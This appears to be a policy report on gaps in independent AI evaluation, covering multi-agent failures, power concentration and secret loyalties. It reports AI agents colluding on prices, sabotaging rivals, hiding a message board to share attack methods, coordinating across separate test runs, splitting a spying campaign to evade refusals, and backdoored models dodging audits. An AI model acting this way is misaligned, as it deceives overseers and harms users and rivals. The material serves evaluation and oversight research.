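The low-risk view is partly right about nuclear weapons, because physical obstacles probably make an attack by a small group with a chatbot very unlikely. But the view also implies that the US government would leave the subject alone, and instead the government spent a year red-teaming Claude and brought ten national laboratories into a taskforce. The potential harm is large enough to justify that effort even if the probability is small. For radiological devices, the probability is harder to dismiss and the likely harm is much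 smaller, so calling them low-risk requires a separate argument, which OpenAI hasn't made.

The law, more than the science, keeps outsiders from evaluating nuclear risk, though the risk is also hard to measure. Outside evaluators aren't allowed to know the correct answers, so a better method wouldn't help them. If measurement were the main obstacle, evaluators who tried would get weak results. Few private groups have tried, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) doesn't publish its results, so outsiders can't tell whether they are weak.

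A lack of funding explains little of why nuclear risk has no specialist independent evaluator. The important methods are secret, and a donor can't buy the security clearance needed to see them. Radiological testing is different, since a few million dollars would probably pay for a team and a private set of questions modelled on those used for biological risk.

A lack of clients helps explain the shortage of specialist evaluators for both nuclear and radiological risk. An American developer that can get nuclear tests from the NNSA has little reason to hire a private firm that knows less. No comparable public programme seems to exist for radiological devices alone, and developers have not asked for one. When the European Commission paid for CBRN work, it got private nuclear and radiological expertise, as would be expected if a lack of clients were an obstacle. A contract for radiological work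 alone would test this explanation more directly, because secrecy would deter capable firms much less than it does in nuclear work.

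## Interactions among many AI agents

An AI agent is a model that plans, acts through software tools and responds to the results. Testing how agents behave together requires no security clearance, and anyone who can pay for several agents can put them in the same simulated office or market. Researchers did this repeatedly in 2026. But they still can't predict which agents will interact in real use, and few companies consider it their job to test those interactions.

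### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

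A report for the Cooperative AI Foundation criticized developers for testing AI systems in isolation. Eighteen months later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described experiments that produced all three failures among copies of Claude.

In the miscoordination test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%.

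Anthropic tested conflict between agents by telling three of them to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, without telling any of them about the others. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals' work. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

In a test of collusion, three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one matched each other's public prices to the penny.

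Testing one agent at a time would have caught little of this. A seller that matches a competitor's public price looks normal, and every agent in the group that chose the wrong candidate would have succeeded at the task alone.

### Why individual results don't add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent working alone checks a program for a dangerous fault 90% of the time. In a team of four, the job belongs to no one in particular, and each agent checks only 40% of the time. If the agents decide independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is:

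1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87

The team is slightly less safe than the single agent and costs about four times as much. Assuming the agents are independent is also optimistic, because copies of one model tend to do the same thing. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name. If all four agents in the example always made the same decision, the team would check only 40% of the time.

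An evaluator who records only agents' average choices can miss large differences in how well groups perform. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose where to send their requests, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers gave each agent a number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each member. With the model Sol, agents sent 160 of 216 requests to option A when their group shared a number and 158 when the numbers differed. But 9 of the 24 groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, and none of the groups with a shared number did.

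Groups of agents can also do harm through steps that each look innocent. Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* how a hacking group used Claude in 2025 to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to other copies of Claude. A test of whether Claude refuses an openly harmful request wouldn't have covered this.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams

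People in a crowd are less likely to help a stranger than someone who is alone, partly because each can leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in AI agents. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), had found that teams could behave worse than the models they were made of.

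In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody unnecessarily, the average cost would be:

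(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They ran each set-up about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 and 1 for the other two models.

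In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, again with conflicting goals, in this case avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The models' order reversed, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer that ran only the news task would have concluded that its best model was safe to use in teams.

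To find the cause, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these behaviours.

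This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task, but not proof, because teams that test their program may differ in other ways from teams that don't. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review each other's code, even when told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a safety specification, written by the manager before dividing up the work, brought the gain to 32 points. The specification seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it didn't make them test more.

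The study's standard of success is debatable. It treats the single agent's choice as correct, but a team that misses more sepsis cases also saves more money, which was the other half of its instructions. Most people would side with the single agent when patients are dying. In a commercial task, it would be less obvious whether a team had behaved badly or just struck a different balance.

### One agent for each user

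A company that runs a whole team of agents can appoint a safety lead, but agents that work for different people often have nobody in charge of the whole group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies this situation using 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce. In each scenario, it compares a single agent acting for everyone with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can send messages to each other. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team.

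The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | What the users share | One agent for everyone, against one per user | A change that helped teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight computing budget | 64% against 30% of the best possible value | A lead told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Software release | Limited testing time before a deadline | 92% against 81% of the best possible value | Telling every agent the order of priority |
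| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84.3% against 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | Strict instructions to book a visit the same day |
| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | One agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often | Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages |

The teams failed for different reasons. In research computing, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. This pattern resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task. Among the personal assistants, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but when that agent paid, it could see the message only 47% to 67% of the time.

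In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better when the agents couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5% in matched runs), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Having a lead agent helped in research computing but made almost no difference to the personal assistants. An evaluator therefore couldn't recommend one safeguard for all four settings.

Some results also depend on whether the evaluator puts the group or the individual user first. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group, but a user whose job was stopped would still have reason to complain.

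The comparison puts teams at a disadvantage because the single agent sees everyone's information and has no competing loyalties. Rival firms, or patients with private medical histories, may not want to give one agent all their information. Most of the harm was minor by the standards of a safety framework, such as wasted computing time or a lost side dish. Paliskara and colleagues included medical requests in some scenarios, and the teams did worse in those too, but nothing in the study was close to a catastrophe.

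### Incidents outside experiments

Real incidents give more reason for concern. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they set up a hidden message board and shared methods of attack, according to Anderson. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. In another case, UK AISI found that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that should have been separate.

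Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in showing that group risks matter, but he is cautious about what the first incident proves. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. The agents that found the message board had probably already started looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour without causing it.

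It is also unclear how much more a group can do than the same agents working separately. When Anthropic had 45 copies of Mythos Preview search for software flaws together, they found 266. Agents working alone found 21 using about a quarter of the compute. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code that the lone agents had no instructions to search. Excluding those, the two methods found a similar number for the same compute.

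### Too many teams to test

Both *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together* report results for teams whose members all run the same model. In real use, the agents will often come from different developers, and the number of possible teams grows quickly. Ten models need ten tests if an evaluator examines each alone. If the evaluator wants to test teams of four, and a team may contain several copies of one model, the number of possible teams is:

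(13 × 12 × 11 × 10) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 715

An eleventh model would add 286 more teams. If the agents have different roles, so that it matters which model is the manager, the original ten models can form 10,000 teams.

Each test also takes a lot of computation. Running an Opus 5 team once through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At that rate, running each of 715 mixtures once would take about 2.4 trillion tokens.

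Evaluators don't have to test every team, just as drug regulators don't test every combination of medicines. They could test every pair of models (55 pairs for ten models, counting each model paired with itself), or test each new model with a fixed panel of partners. Using a panel would cost about as much as testing each model alone, but it would miss failures that only occur in unusual mixtures of models. It would also need a standing organisation to update the partners as the market changed.

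### Who should test a mixed team

Suppose a travel company buys a booking agent built on one developer's model and a payment agent built on another's. Each agent passes its own tests, but together they charge customers for trips that don't exist, because each treats the other's message as confirmation.

Neither developer was in a good position to find this fault, because each lacks access to the other's unreleased models and doesn't know what instructions the travel company will write. The travel company knows which models and instructions it is combining, but it may have nobody who can test AI models, and either developer can change its model without warning. If a customer also uses an agent to book, the system includes a model that none of the three companies chose.

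The law does little to address interactions among agents. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that emerging liability rules for AI agents assume a single agent, although a main agent often passes tasks to others built by different companies. The EU Code of Practice and the Illinois audit law have a similar limitation. They place duties on the developer of a model, who could comply with both without ever testing that model alongside another developer's.

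*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The further a company is from the first situation, the fewer problems it can fix by itself.

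This suggests that the travel company should test its own combination, since it chose the parts and can replace them. Developers would have to warn the company before changing a model. On a shared marketplace, the operator is the obvious choice to arrange testing, because it can require a test before entry. No one controls entry to the open internet, so testing agents there would probably need public money.

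### The nearest organisations to a specialist

Andon Labs, a private company, has the strongest claim to being a specialist independent evaluator in this area. It makes Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which AI agents run competing vending machines. Anderson found that this was the only multi-agent test in developers' system cards, apart from some basic ones in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. It has also produced findings that a developer could use. Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds, and Anthropic traced this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which did not have that training. But a vending market can't show how agents would behave in a clinic or a shared codebase, so Andon Labs is a specialist in one setting more than in the whole risk area.

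Academic groups have the expertise but don't follow each new release. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 between 2021 and 2025 to set up FOCAL, a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that the foundation describes as laying theoretical foundations for the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers built CooperBench and found that two coding agents working together did worse than one. CooperBench measures whether agents can cooperate on code, which is only a small part of whether they are safe together.

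Government bodies work on related problems but don't specialise in this one. UK AISI noticed the coordination between copies of Mythos 5 during cyber attack tests. Another British agency, ARIA, runs the Scaling Trust programme, whose projects are listed in *Funded projects*. The programme mainly aims to develop ways for agents to make secure agreements, so testing other companies' models would be a secondary activity at most. The European Commission's lot for agent-testing software could give evaluators better tools, but it doesn't list group failures as a risk to assess.

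Much of the best research depends on an AI developer. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported both *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together*, and each has at least one co-author at the company. The results are not favourable to Claude, so there is no sign that Anthropic softened them. But fellowships are temporary, and an independent evaluator would have to choose which models to test next.

### What the grants bought

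Funding for this area has grown. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with support from Google's charitable arm, opened a joint funding call worth up to $10 million (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The grants last one or two years, and the full amount would cover ten at the $1 million maximum or about 33 at $300,000.

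The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* is a call for basic research on large populations of agents that belong to different people. The funders expect the market to solve some of the problems and want to fund work on the rest. They planned to choose the winners in autumn 2026, so the money has had little time to produce results.

Earlier grants were smaller or more scattered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. One, at the Institute for Decentralized AI, was about overseeing networks of agents. The Foresight Institute also invites proposals on safe interaction among agents and has funded the Cooperative AI Foundation.

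Training new researchers is cheaper, and many people want the training. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for its 2026 doctoral fellowships and chose 14, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. One fellow is building a test environment with decoy agents that try to draw others into collusion. The number of applications weakens the argument that funders would pay for more work if more people applied, though doctoral students are not yet experienced evaluators.

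The support is small compared with the cost of these experiments. The next round offers each fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, and no longer covers tuition or living costs, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. At a hypothetical average price of $1 per million tokens, running an Opus 5 team once through the scenarios in *Worse Together* would cost $3,400. Running each scenario 20 times, as the researchers usually did, would cost $68,000 for that one model, almost ten years of a fellow's budget.

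### Why nobody tests groups of agents full time

The view that the risk is low has more support here than for manipulation. Reid and colleagues consulted banks, insurers, marketplaces and start-ups, and found that few organisations yet connect their agents on purpose. The Delphi panel also did not rank multi-agent risk among the five most severe risks. But agents belonging to different people already interact through shared calendars and codebases, and the attack on Hugging Face happened before most companies had connected their agents. Anthropic's experiments and Google DeepMind's funding also suggest that developers do not consider the risk negligible.

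Measurement is an obstacle because even a large, precise result for one team of agents is poor evidence about another. A 59-point gap shrank to 3 points when the same model moved from patients to news. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives another reason for caution, since better scores for individual models may not mean better groups. Evaluators can still help a company test a particular team before using it.

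The prediction about missing funders was right until recently but is now only partly right. Usable methods exist, and Srinivasan and colleagues have released the software for their experiments. Funding is also available for projects, but grants have mostly not funded permanent teams. The FOCAL laboratory is the exception, but it works on theory.

The main reason this area has no specialist evaluator is a lack of clients. Developers commission tests of their own models, but no single developer owns a group of agents built on different companies' models. The companies that combine agents have more reason to care, but no law clearly requires them to test the combination, and few have built systems complex enough to worry them. The first serious customer may well be a marketplace that admits outside agents, because buyers would leave if the sellers' agents formed a cartel.

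## Concentration of power

A model that could help someone take power usually has an owner, unlike a mixed group of agents, but the owner may be the one trying to take power. An evaluator would then need the owner's permission to begin.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions for extreme power concentration: AI helps a person or small group acquire power, other people lose theirs, and the loss becomes entrenched. A company that grows rich, or a president who wins by a landslide, gains power without posing this danger.

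### How a small group could take control

The first full account of the risk was *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who seizes a state needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. A leader whose AI systems did this work would need far fewer willing people. The main risks the report describes are AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with a secret loyalty, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models.

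A head of government could take over a state from within by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader even when the law forbids it. Someone without high office could secretly train a model to serve them, then wait for an army or ministry to adopt it.

A company might also become too strong for any government to restrain. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects armies, police and auditors to rely increasingly on AI for protection against other people's AI. For now, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few months of each other in AI development, so customers can switch between them. If one company's models greatly accelerated its own research, its rivals might not catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman has described one company dominating all the others as one of three possible endgames, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines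 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, gives the company route less weight. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The company route adds up to only about 8%, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are largely gut estimates, so the order of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages.

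Power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Hadshar describes a scenario in which voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

An evaluator checking for loss of control would pass a model that obeys perfectly, which is the kind of model a usurper needs. One objection to treating concentration of power as a separate risk is that a usurper would have to trust the AI and could hardly use people to supervise it. A misaligned model could then take power for itself, as a commenter argued in an online discussion of Forethought's report. If so, existing tests for deception also offer some protection against coups.

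### Whether models help people take power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of this. It contains 576 requests for practical help, divided equally into three types. In the first, the user gains power at nobody's expense. In the second, someone else loses power and the user gains none. In the third, a power grab, the user takes power from someone else. Another 192 requests shift no power but touch on things that models often refuse, such as dark fiction. The researchers sent all 768 requests to 24 models, half American and half Chinese, and had another model judge whether each answer gave any significant help.

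| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| User gains, nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses, user doesn't gain | 14.5% |
| Power grab | 23.6% |
| Comparison requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

Models refused 13.8% of requests to help take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to help take it from a whole society. Refusals of the comparison requests showed no such trend, so the models seem to respond to how many people would lose power.

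Models refused fewer than half of the requests to take power from a society. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the requests specified no method and involved no harmful or illegal means. Many legitimate ambitions take power from somebody, such as running for office against an incumbent. There appears to be no published test of whether leading models would help with plainly illegitimate seizures of power, such as cancelling an election or ignoring a court's ruling.

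The refusal rate also partly reflects general caution. Models that refused many power grabs tended to refuse many of the comparison requests too. An evaluator who reported only the rate for power grabs could mistake a generally cautious model for one that refuses power grabs in particular.

Martorell and colleagues found that the user's existing power had no detectable effect within any of the three types of request, and only a modest effect when they pooled all three. This matters because a dominant party taking more power poses a greater risk of concentration than a newcomer challenging that party.

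The test also sent each model only one message, so a persistent user might get more help than the models gave in the test. The models answered with reasoning switched off, and a preliminary check on eight models suggested that reasoning makes refusals less common.

A test of whether a model helps people gain or keep power illegitimately could use matched pairs of requests. In one request, a minister asks for help postponing an election through the constitutional procedure. In the other, the minister asks for help bypassing that procedure. A good model would treat the two differently. Lawyers from several countries would have to write and check the pairs, since an act that is lawful in one country may be a coup in another.

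The test would also need to include requests from people resisting a usurper. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help people evade rules even when an illegitimate authority is behind them. Training a model to avoid anything connected with power could therefore help people who already hold power.

### Whether a model favours its developer

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether a company's models discuss its own controversies more favourably than other companies'. After registering their plan in advance, they asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories, using 25 differently worded prompts, and scored how favourable each answer was.

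Finke and Casper found strong evidence (p < 0.00001) that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favour their own company, but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model always defends its own company and always condemns the others. xAI's models scored 0.15. A user would be unlikely to notice a bias of this size, but a company could benefit from it across millions of conversations.

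The bias doesn't show up in every test. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a forecasting test in which models estimated how likely today's kind of AI is to reach human-level general intelligence by 2035. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimates whether or not the question mentioned OpenAI.

A model's favouritism towards its developer doesn't prove that anyone intended it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were a fictional system called Kingo, and the models then preferred Kingo's fictional developer. An evaluator could similarly give a model a false identity and check whether its preference changes to match. A preference that stayed with the real developer would be more suspicious than one that changed with the identity.

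None of these experiments tests whether a model would do something for its developer that it would refuse anyone else. *PowerBench* could be adapted to test this, because it already varies who is asking. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled. No published version seems to present the user as the developer's chief executive, which is the case that matters most here.

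### Whether an audit can find a hidden loyalty

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular party's interests and hidden this from the people who use or check it. The paper gives Grok 4 as a near example. In July 2025, users found that the model consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. Musk's company xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

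In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built secretly loyal models to see whether auditors could catch them. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger and 1% of those about a different politician.

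The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They used five fixed techniques, including direct questions, with varying amounts of prior knowledge. The table gives the results for the three main models.

| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| What triggers this loyalty | 0% |
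| Which politician it serves | 0–17%, depending on technique and model |

The 17% in the last row is 5 of 30 responses, so an auditor who knew the politician and kept asking would probably have seen the loyalty more than once. But a real auditor would have to guess whom a model serves, and the candidates could include every powerful person, company and state. Detection was also rarer in versions trained on data with a smaller share of bad examples.

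Asking at random is hopeless if the trigger is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 100,000 meets the condition and the loyalty shows in 70% of those. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, an auditor would need:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.7 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 428,000 conversations

The auditor would also have to recognise the one answer that mattered.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model read 100 random examples from each training set and rate how worrying they were. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms. An evaluator therefore needs to see the developer's training data, which ordinary access doesn't provide.

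Earlier experiments also support giving evaluators deeper access. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a game in which four teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and only those three found the objective. In another experiment, talking to models was not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

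These were small or older models, so a loyalty hidden in a leading model might be easier or harder to find. The nearest evidence, from *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, is discouraging. The paper describes Hacker-Opus, a version of Claude that researchers trained to cheat. It joined in simulated cyber attacks, yet normal tests of its behaviour barely revealed a problem. Although Hacker-Opus wasn't secretly serving a person, an auditor looking for that kind of loyalty would start with much the same tests.

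### When the client is the suspect

A dishonest developer could give the evaluator a model it hasn't tampered with and use a different one. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to confirm that the model it tested is the one in use, and see a record of everyone who had changed it. A developer can grant this access by contract, but a developer with something to hide wouldn't agree to it.

The most important models may be ones the public never uses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, finds that developers disclose their internal use of AI voluntarily and sporadically, using their own measures. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people still make the major decisions. Monitoring software there flags about 100,000 records of agents'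 work each week, and staff read about 50 of them.

Pistillo and colleagues are worried about misaligned AI, but having AI agents do employees' work also makes a corporate power grab easier. Employees who write the code and read the logs can refuse an improper order or report it, and when agents do that work, fewer people can do either. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to set a reporting standard. This would help a government monitor a company, but it wouldn't help outsiders check how the government itself uses AI.

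Someone other than the suspect would therefore have to commission the test. No legislature, court, investor or foreign government appears to have done so yet, so the table is based on their general powers.

| Possible buyer | Access it could secure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Documents and testimony, and the model itself if it passes a law | The leader's own party may control it |
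| Court | Models and records relevant to a case | Somebody has to sue first, and claims of state secrecy can limit disclosure |
| Investors | Whatever their contracts and board seats allow | They profit if the company dominates, and can't inspect government systems |
| Foreign government | Models sold in its market | It can't reach another state's military systems, and may want the power for itself |

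A legislature has the best combination of motive and authority to set up an evaluator, provided it acts before a crisis. It could fund the evaluator several years ahead, let members of more than one party appoint its head, and give it a legal right to examine models that the government uses. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, didn't need the developers' consent to test public chatbots, but an audit for hidden loyalty would need their consent.

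In the United States, by contrast, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive the reports or impose sanctions. A strong board could restrain a chief executive, but it would be poorly placed to commission a test of whether the company itself was becoming too powerful.

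Audits for secret loyalties are the part of this area most likely to find ordinary customers, because the client isn't always the suspect. If a foreign intelligence service or a rogue employee planted a secret loyalty in a model, the developer would be a victim and would want to find it, as would an army that had bought the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy from several suppliers and to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the model's maker.

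### Leaving the problem to the law

Some of the best protections against a power grab don't involve testing models. Constitutions divide authority, competition law can break up or restrain a dominant company, and security rules limit who can alter an important system. A model's good behaviour adds little protection if the person who controls it can retrain it to remove its refusals soon after it passes an audit.

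A clean audit could also do harm by reassuring people too much. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and that an audit would catch one in five such loyalties. After a clean audit, the chance is still about 8%. If the legislator hears only that the model passed and relaxes the rules on its use, the audit has made matters worse.

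Even without new audits, security specialists may also have an advantage over anyone trying to make secret or unauthorised changes to a model, its training data or the systems that train it. Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages, though they still have work to do.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply. Law, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company declares openly, but a secret one is designed to escape all three, so someone needs a technical way to find it. Access controls on the training system don't solve this either if the chief executive can override them.

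The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services above competitors' similar ones, and a California bill would do much the same. Applying such a rule to chatbots would require a test much like Finke and Casper's, because a regulator could not detect a small bias by reading a few answers.

Audits may give false comfort, which is a good reason for auditors to publish their detection rate alongside each verdict. An auditor could measure that rate by first testing its methods on models in which someone else had planted loyalties. It could also examine training data and records of changes, and repeat the audit after each major update. These steps would not stop a leader who already controlled the army and the courts. They would be most useful earlier, while a legislature or a customer could still refuse to adopt the model.

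### What naming the risk has achieved

Martorell and colleagues note that in 2024 a United Nations advisory body listed power concentration among the dangers of AI. Anthropic's constitution for Claude states that the model should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says in its principles that it opposes the erosion of civic participation. The two companies' documents guide how a model should behave, but they don't commit either company to an outside test before release. The rules that do require tests or audits, in OpenAI's own framework, the EU Code of Practice and American state law, mostly omit power concentration.

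Naming the risk has still helped independent researchers somewhat. Finke and Casper checked Claude's behaviour against Anthropic's stated wish that it not "privilege Anthropic's interests", and found that it fell short. *PowerBench* cites both companies' principles as a reason to test. But academics ran these studies by choice, on models already on sale, and no developer had to respond to the results.

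Formation Research, where Lamerton works, is the closest to becoming a specialist evaluator. It is still hiring its founding team and plans another 6 to 12 months of research on secret loyalties. It might then audit models for developers and governments, according to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*.

### Why nobody audits for power grabs

Developers and governments have mostly left this area alone. Their inaction is consistent with the risk being low, but it is poor evidence of safety, because a company or leader who wanted more power would also leave the area alone. The independent judgement of the Delphi panel of experts suggests that the risk is not low.

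Hidden loyalty is hard to measure, and outside audits found nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model served. Favouritism is easier to measure, and someone could already run Finke and Casper's method on each new model. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why tests of plainly illegitimate requests are missing, since matched pairs would be fairly easy to write.

This area lacks a specialist independent evaluator partly because it lacks funders. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts a few dozen people working on the risk at a handful of organisations, and fewer working on it full time. BlueDot Impact, which mainly runs AI safety courses, funded *PowerBench*. A modest grant could pay a small team to repeat the published tests on every major release, without asking developers for permission.

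Funding alone wouldn't give that team access to a training system or a defence ministry, so the lack of a client is a larger obstacle to finding a hidden loyalty than the lack of money. The prediction that evaluators appear once there is a buyer is untested in this area, because nobody has tried to buy an evaluation. Formation Research may provide the first test. If its methods work but no developer, army or legislature hires it, more grants won't be enough, and a law will have to create the client.

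## Harms to society at large

Besides enabling deliberate power grabs, AI can harm a society without anyone intending it. A single chatbot conversation or automated decision may do no noticeable damage. The harm appears when millions of them have similar effects, and usually several companies' models have contributed.

### How small effects add up

| Harm | How it builds up | What else contributes |
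|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A tool rates one group slightly too low in thousands of hiring or medical decisions | The employer's or hospital's own records and rules |
| Lost jobs | Employers leave posts empty because AI can do part of the work | The state of the economy |
| Emotional dependence | People turn to a chatbot a little more often and to friends a little less | Loneliness that began before the chatbot |
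| Damage to public knowledge | False AI-written text spreads, and fewer people write down what they know | Human misinformation and social media |
| Gradual loss of human influence | People and institutions hand over one decision after another | Competition, which punishes those who refuse |

Discrimination is the easiest of these harms to trace. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick et al., 2026) cites medical algorithms that learned from past spending on patients and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Researchers can find this fault by comparing an algorithm's ratings with patients' actual health. Damage to public knowledge is much harder to trace. The paper also cites research in which AI-written health misinformation was indistinguishable from human-written misinformation, so an investigator may not know whether any model wrote a false claim, let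 alone which one.

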